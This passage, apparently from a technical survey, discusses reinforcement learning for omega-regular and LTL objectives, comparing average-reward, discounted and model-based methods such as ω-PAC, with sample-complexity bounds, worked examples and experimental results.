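then adds αd to Q(s, a) and ηαd to r̄, where α is the step size and η a positive constant. For a suitable c, the learner converges to a policy with the highest satisfaction probability. The theorem requires shrinking step sizes and updates of all state-action pairs at comparable frequencies. It also requires the values to be unique up to an added constant, which not every communicating environment guarantees. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, drop the uniqueness condition for a related algorithm, RVI Q-learning, and prove that its estimates converge to a set of solutions. Both theorems are asymptotic.

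The method can also maximise an ordinary average reward among the policies that meet the objective. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in a workshop and has to visit a charger infinitely often. If it works for k steps between visits, it earns k/(k + 2) per step, which increases with k. To average 1 and still meet the objective, it has to keep increasing k forever, which needs infinite memory. The reward machine therefore gives the ordinary reward most of the time, but at each step it switches with a small probability to a mode that penalises the robot until its next accepting transition. For any ε, a small enough switching probability and a large enough reset penalty give a finite-memory policy that is within ε of the best. Both values again depend on the environment.

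### Experiments with and without resets

Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with Q-learning under the sink scheme and the two-discount scheme. In one experiment, where no method could restart the environment, they drew 200 random combinations of parameters for each method and benchmark and trained each for 10 million steps. On many benchmarks, every policy learned under either discounted scheme had a satisfaction probability of 0. On every benchmark, at least some combinations for the average-reward method produced policies with a satisfaction probability of 1.

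This is good evidence that the method can learn without restarts. It is weaker evidence for average reward itself, because the discounted schemes lacked the reset action for the automaton and might have done much better with it.

In another experiment, the discounted schemes could restart the environment, but the average-reward method still could not. The researchers tuned all methods by hand for speed and used a model checker to confirm that the policies were optimal. The table shows training times in seconds, averaged over five runs, for four of the ten benchmarks.

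| Benchmark | Product states | Average reward | Sink | Two discounts | Reset penalty c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small frozen lake | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 | −1 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 | −1 |
| Adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 | −150 |
| Double grid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 | −2 |

The average-reward method was the fastest on three of the ten benchmarks and the slowest on three, a respectable result given that the learner has to recover from its own mistakes. On seven other benchmarks that also had an ordinary reward, it always met the objective with probability 1. Its average reward was within 0.1 of the best on all seven and within 0.004 on six.

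The penalties in the last column show the tuning problem again. A penalty of 1 was enough on eight benchmarks, but the researchers used 150 on another, and they had a model checker to confirm the result. The best satisfaction probability is 1 on all of these benchmarks, so they don't test how average reward performs when even the best policy sometimes fails.

### What the finite-sample bounds depend on

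Average-reward learning has finite-sample bounds that depend on how long the robot's starting state continues to affect its later states, rather than on γ.

One such measure is the span of the bias function. The bias of a state is the extra total reward an optimal policy collects from that state, compared with earning the long-run average at every step. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias.

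For example, take two rooms, one with a charger that gives a reward of 1 per step. Whatever the robot does, it moves to the other room with probability p at each step. Let ρ be its average reward and x the advantage of starting in the charging room. In each room, ρ must equal the immediate reward plus the expected change in bias:

empty room: ρ = px

charging room: ρ = 1 − px.

Therefore ρ = 1/2 and x = 1/(2p). The average reward is the same for every p, but the span grows without limit as p approaches 0, because a robot that starts in the wrong room stays there longer.

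Zurek and Chen proved that learning a policy within ε of the best average reward takes on the order of SAH · log(SA/δ)/ε² samples, where H is an upper bound on the span. Like their bound for discounted rewards, this one is optimal up to a constant factor among methods that fix the number of samples in advance. They again solve an estimated MDP, here with a discount factor of

γ = 1 − ε/(802H).

A user who knows the span can therefore calculate how close to 1 the discount factor has to be.

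For Q-learning, the known bounds rely on mixing, which is how quickly the influence of past states fades. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, assume in the simplest case that with probability at least β, the next state comes from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the current state or action. Errors then shrink as they did with the discount, with 1 − β in place of γ. Their worst-case bound is of order SA/(β⁵ε²) and applies to estimates for a slightly modified problem that penalises departures from a known reference policy. In the two rooms, β is 2p, because moving to the other room with probability p is the same as picking a room by a fair coin flip with probability 2p.

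The table shows both bounds per state-action pair for ε = 0.05, without constants and logarithms. (In the Q-learning column, ε is the error of the value estimates, not of the average reward.)

| p | Span | Estimated model (Zurek and Chen) | Q-learning (Roger and colleagues) | 1 − γ for the estimated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.001 | 500 | 200,000 | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
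| 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 | 2 × 10⁸ | 10³¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Some algorithms don't need the span as an input. Zurek and Chen show that solving the estimated MDP without a discount also works in communicating environments, with the diameter in place of the span. The diameter is the average time the robot needs to travel the fastest route between the two states that are furthest apart. The learner can run without knowing this number, but the user needs it to work out how many samples are enough. The constant hidden in the rate from *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) also has to depend on the environment, so the user needs to know something about the environment to work out a sample size there too.

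### Why the bounds don't carry over directly

These bounds assume that the environment is at least weakly communicating. Neither the nursery's product MDP, which has a trap, nor the general construction of Le and colleagues, in which the set E never shrinks during a run, meets this assumption.

The product of Kazemi and colleagues qualifies, but a near-optimal average reward may not be enough. If the best policy charges once every 100 steps, a policy that never charges is within 0.01 of it. The user would have to choose an ε smaller than the gap between the best policy and any policy that fails, and this gap depends on the environment. A harsh reset penalty c also increases the number of samples needed, because the bounds are for rewards between 0 and 1, and rescaling rewards that go down to c shrinks the gap by a factor of 1 + |c|.

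Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, worked out what has to be added for a robot that must visit a target infinitely often. In the hall example with r = 1/2, waiting satisfies the objective with probability 1 if q is one in a million and with probability 0 if q is 0. An average-reward learner that is rewarded for charging can ignore the difference between these two values of q, because it changes the average by only about a millionth, but a learner for the omega-regular objective has to detect it, which takes about 1/q samples.

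Their algorithm uses a generative model and has three steps:

1. Sample every state-action pair and compute the largest end components from the transitions seen.
2. Merge each component into a single state with an extra action, "stay", which leads to success if the component contains a target.
3. Solve the smaller problem with a reward of 1 per step after success, so that the average reward is the probability of success.

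After the merging, an average-reward bound does apply. The total is about 1/p + B/ε² samples per pair, up to logarithmic factors, where the first term is for finding the end components and the second is for the average-reward part. The smallest nonzero probability of a transition inside an end component is p, and B is the longest average time that any deterministic memoryless policy takes to enter a bottom component. Wagner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. With p = 10⁻⁶, B = 3 and ε = 0.05, the first term is about a million samples per pair and the second is about 1,200.

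The user no longer has to guess γ or ζ but needs bounds on p and B, which depend on the same unknown transition probabilities. For users without these bounds, Wagner and colleagues set B = N^(1/4) and ε = N^(−1/4), where N is the number of samples per pair, and prove that the algorithm converges with probability 1 as N grows. After a million samples per pair, B is about 32, which is valid only if every policy settles within that many steps on average, and the user can't tell from the samples whether this is true.

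## What has to be known or changed to get a finite-sample bound

A user can compute the sample size for Wagner and colleagues' algorithm only if they can supply p and B. Other finite guarantees have similar requirements, since no bound in terms of the environment's size alone is possible. The user must either know something else about the environment or change the objective. A user can also train without a guarantee and test the finished policy, but the test requires outside knowledge too.

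### How long a run takes to settle

Perez and colleagues measure an environment's difficulty by its ε-recurrence time T. For a fixed memoryless policy, this is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run visits every state of some bottom component twice. For an environment, it is the largest such number over all deterministic memoryless policies. Once a run has visited every state of a bottom component twice, we can tell which states it will keep visiting, so T steps are usually enough to tell whether it meets the objective.

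The proof needs the second round of visits to start after the first is complete. The published definition only counts visits, which is too weak. Suppose a robot starts in a kitchen, moves to the hall with probability 0.02 per step, and returns from the hall with probability q. For every q above 0, the two rooms form one bottom component, and the robot visits the kitchen infinitely often with probability 1. Within 200 steps, it spends at least two steps in each room with probability above 0.95, however small q is. But a learner that has never seen the robot return would conclude that it stays in the hall forever. If the robot has to visit both rooms and then visit both again, it must return at least once, and T grows like 1/q.

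### The ω-PAC algorithm

Perez and colleagues' algorithm, ω-PAC, takes T as an input. It is model-based, so it estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them:

1. A state-action pair counts as unknown until the learner has sampled it k times. In the learner's model, unknown pairs lead straight to an accepting sink.
2. The learner computes the best policy for this model and follows it for T steps from the starting state.
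3. When a pair reaches k samples, its observed frequencies replace the sink.
4. The learner stops once it knows every action in every state that the policy can reach within T steps.

The optimistic sink makes the learner explore. If the learner's policy is far from optimal, its high value in the model must come from unknown pairs, so the learner is likely to reach one of them soon.

The number k has to be large enough for every estimated probability to be within ε/(|S|T) of the true one. The model's satisfaction probability for any deterministic memoryless policy is then off by at most 3ε. Choosing between policies doubles the possible loss, to 6ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

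k = ln(2|S||A|/δ) · |S|²T²/(2ε²).

In one of the paper's experiments, a robot on a small grid has to visit two cells again and again without getting stuck in a trap. Its moves are diagonal commands. Each takes it in one of the two corresponding directions with probability 0.4 each, and leaves it in place with probability 0.2. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19 for ε = 0.05. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives

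k = ln(960) · (12 × 19)²/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 7.1 × 10⁷,

or about 3.4 billion samples for all 48 pairs. This guarantees a policy within 0.3 of the best, with probability at least 0.9. A guarantee of 0.05 would need a sixth of the ε and therefore at least 36 times as many samples.

The program finished in about 40 minutes, and every policy Perez and colleagues saw it return was optimal. In a second experiment, on a chain of eight states, a much smaller k was usually enough. The formula is therefore conservative, but a user who chooses a smaller k loses the guarantee.

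### If the user knows only the smallest probability

T depends on the transition probabilities, so a user rarely knows it. A lower bound p_min on the nonzero probabilities may be easier to justify, for example from the specifications of a motor or a sensor. Perez and colleagues show that

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2)/ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

The proof assumes the worst case, in which the robot can go round its component only by one path of |S| steps, each with probability p_min. On the grid, p_min is 0.2 and 0.2¹² is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the bound on T is about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ instead of 19. Since k grows with T², ω-PAC would need about 9 × 10²⁵ samples per pair.

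There is a cheaper way to use p_min. A transition with probability at least p_min stays unseen in n samples with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With 12 states and 4 actions there are at most 576 possible transitions, so

n ≥ ln(576/0.1)/(−ln(1 − p_min))

samples per pair are enough to see all of them with probability at least 0.9.

| p_min | Bound on T | Samples per pair to see every transition |
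|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 39 |
| 0.01 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 862 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁷³ | 8.7 million |

The learner then knows all end components, but it still has to find the policy most likely to reach an accepting one. This can take very long, as in the ladder example, where the robot climbs the ladder only after many attempts, but the learner can now detect when it has finished.

It does so by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the best satisfaction probability, a method that Palasamudram and colleagues take from Ashok and others. Suppose an action led to the goal in 900 of 1,000 samples and to a trap in the other 100. With 99% confidence for each frequency, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at 0.051. The learner subtracts this error from both frequencies, leaving about 0.10 of the probability unassigned. Counting the unassigned part as failure gives a lower bound of 0.85, and counting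 it as success gives an upper bound of 0.95.

The learner needs p_min to handle loops. Two states that lead only to each other can keep an upper bound of 1 forever, because each state's bound is computed from the other's. The learner has to merge them into one state, but only after it has enough samples to rule out an unseen exit at the chosen confidence level. With p_min = 0.001 and a 1% risk of error for each state-action pair, this takes about 4,600 samples of every pair in the loop. If the true smallest transition probability is below the user's p_min, the learner may merge states that do have an exit, and the bounds can be wrong.

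The regret bound of Majumdar and colleagues also relies on p_min. Their learner plans for the most favourable environment consistent with its data and sets a deadline for each episode. The bound depends on the longest deadline so far, which is available during training. Their smallest grid has five states and four actions, and a move fails with probability 0.1. If no deadline exceeds 50 steps, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after about 9 billion episodes, with probability at least 0.8. Before training, a user has to assume the worst-case deadline, which raises the number of episodes to about 4 × 10¹⁶. On a larger grid with 17 states, the measured regret fell sharply within the first few episodes.

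Majumdar and colleagues ran these experiments on reach-avoid tasks and assumed the learner already knew which transitions were possible. For other LTL formulas, the learner has to find this out first, and their sample bound for that step grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Why reachability needs less

A finite run is enough to establish that a goal has been reached, which makes F goal easier to learn than the nursery task. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) gives a PAC guarantee for reachability that relies on a single parameter, the expected conditional distance, which is roughly the average number of steps to the goal among runs that reach it.

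Suppose the successful runs of an optimal policy take D steps on average. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of them take longer than D/ε steps, so ending every run after D/ε steps lowers this policy's success rate by at most ε. With D = 20 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 400 steps. Removing the limit cannot lower any policy's probability of reaching the goal. A near-optimal policy for the shortened task is therefore near-optimal for the original one, and the shortened task has an ordinary PAC bound.

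The second half of this argument fails for "never enter the danger zone", because avoiding it for 400 steps doesn't mean avoiding it forever. It also fails for "again and again". Wagner and colleagues found the same difference in their sample bounds. If the target states are absorbing, meaning that a robot that reaches one stays there, about B/ε² samples per pair are enough. The 1/p term, which accounts for the samples needed to find the end components, disappears.

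### Changing the objective

Someone without such knowledge can choose an objective that can be decided in a finite number of steps, for example by fixing a horizon and using a version of LTL for finite runs. But Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that on a finite run, GF φ and FG φ both mean only that φ holds at the last step. The nursery task would then require the robot to be at the baby and the charger at the same time, which is impossible, so the user has to write a new task, such as "complete 50 laps within 1,000 steps without entering the danger zone".

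Alur and colleagues study another option, discounted LTL, which keeps the temporal operators but gives every run a value between 0 and 1. With a discount factor λ below 1:

- F φ is worth λⁿ if φ first holds after n steps, and 0 if it never does.
- G φ is worth 1 − λⁿ if φ first fails after n steps, and 1 if it never does.
- "Not" turns a value x into 1 − x, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller.

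These values are uniformly continuous, like those of the two-discount scheme. For λ = 0.99, everything after about 300 steps changes the value by at most 0.05. Alur and colleagues use this continuity to prove that there is a PAC algorithm that needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities, although their general construction again requires storing the whole history. If all operators share one λ, a finite reward machine produces exactly the right discounted reward. Q-learning's known sample bounds then apply, so changing the objective can give even a model-free learner a finite-sample guarantee.

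The best policy under discounted LTL may differ from the one most likely to satisfy the original objective. Suppose the objective is to stay on a platform forever. One policy fails at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays on forever, so its satisfaction probability is 0.9. Another always falls after exactly 1,000 steps, so its satisfaction probability is 0. With λ = 0.99, discounted LTL gives the first policy a value of 0.9 and the second a value of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996. It ranks the first policy higher only if λ is above about 0.9977, and if the fall comes later, λ has to be closer to 1.

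This resembles the threshold for γ, except that λ is now part of the task. If the robot's mission lasts 500 steps, the second policy really is better. The user has to justify λ as a description of what they want, instead of finding a hidden threshold.

Some formulas also change meaning under discounting. "Always p, and eventually not p" is a contradiction in LTL, but in discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, a run in which p is true for 69 steps and then false has a value of about 0.5. A policy that can choose when to make p false does best by waiting 69 steps.

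### Testing the finished policy

Testing a finished policy takes far fewer samples than a guarantee for the training. Perez and colleagues sketch a test that needs only T and the ability to restart the environment:

1. Run the policy for T steps and record which product states follow one another.
2. Find the bottom component of this recorded graph, and count the run as a success if the component is accepting.
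3. Repeat this C times and compute the fraction of successes.

Cutting the runs off after T steps shifts the expected fraction by at most ε. With C = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, the sampling error is also at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and T = 19, the test needs 600 runs, or 11,400 steps, to measure the satisfaction probability to within 0.1 with probability at least 0.9. The test works for any memoryless policy on the product, including one from Q-learning with an arbitrary ζ, and T has to be valid only for that policy.

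The result bounds the policy's own satisfaction probability. If all 600 runs succeed, that probability is at least 0.9, so the policy is also within 0.1 of the best, since no policy can exceed 1. If 480 succeed, the user knows that the probability is between 0.7 and 0.9 but not whether another policy would do better. To find out, the user needs an upper bound on the best satisfaction probability, such as the one that a model-based learner computes.

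If the assumed T is too small, the test's runs can be too short to reveal a rare failure. For example, if a robot falls from its accepting loop with probability one in a million per step, a user who assumes T is 1,000 has a 55% chance of seeing no fall in any of the 600 runs. The true T is in the millions, because the only bottom component is the trap after the fall, and most runs take that long to reach it.

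A user who knows p_min can check the loop directly. A fixed policy on 12 product states has at most 144 possible transitions. If p_min is 0.2, then 33 visits to each state reveal all of them with probability at least 0.9. If p_min is one in a million, this takes about 7.3 million visits to each state. Once the user knows the bottom components, each test run can stop as soon as it enters one, so the user doesn't have to choose T. The check stores only which states follow one another under a single policy, so even a user who chose model-free training to save memory may have enough for it.

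### Model-free bounds so far

As of 2026, no published model-free learner appears to have a finite-sample bound for the satisfaction probability of general omega-regular objectives, even when the user supplies T or p_min. The algorithms of Perez, Majumdar and Wagner and their colleagues all record transitions. So does the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, who leave a model-free version to future work.

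The closest result is for reachability. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, study games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. Each player sees only the states in which it has to move, so neither can estimate the transition probabilities. Instead, the players work backwards from the last step of a shortened game, trying actions repeatedly to find a good one for each state and step. The number of samples is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the expected conditional distance, 1/ε and 1/δ. The result also covers MDPs, which are games with only one player. However, the algorithm keeps a growing collection of step-dependent policies, which can take more memory than a model would.

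For general objectives, knowing T would at least make it possible to choose ζ without guessing. Under any deterministic memoryless policy in the sink scheme, a run enters its bottom component within T steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If such a run fails, it has taken at most T accepting transitions, so setting 1 − ζ = ε/T keeps its probability of reaching the sink to at most ε. The surrogate then overestimates the value of any such policy by at most 2ε, and the policy with the highest surrogate value loses at most 2ε. For the grid with T = 19, this gives ζ ≈ 0.9974 and a loss of at most 0.1.

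The remaining obstacle is the delay before the reward, which again requires γ to be close to 1. At this ζ, with 20 steps between accepting transitions, 1 − γ must be about 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ to keep the discounting loss below 0.05. The factor (1 − γ)⁻⁴ in the sample bound for Q-learning is then about 5 × 10²⁰, whereas ω-PAC needs 7.1 × 10⁷ samples per pair. ω-PAC avoids this problem because it finds accepting components in its model instead of learning from a delayed reward.

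The Q-learning bound also assumes a generative model. Without one, a model-free method would need to explore as systematically as ω-PAC does and identify a promising loop before thousands of steps of delayed reward confirm it.
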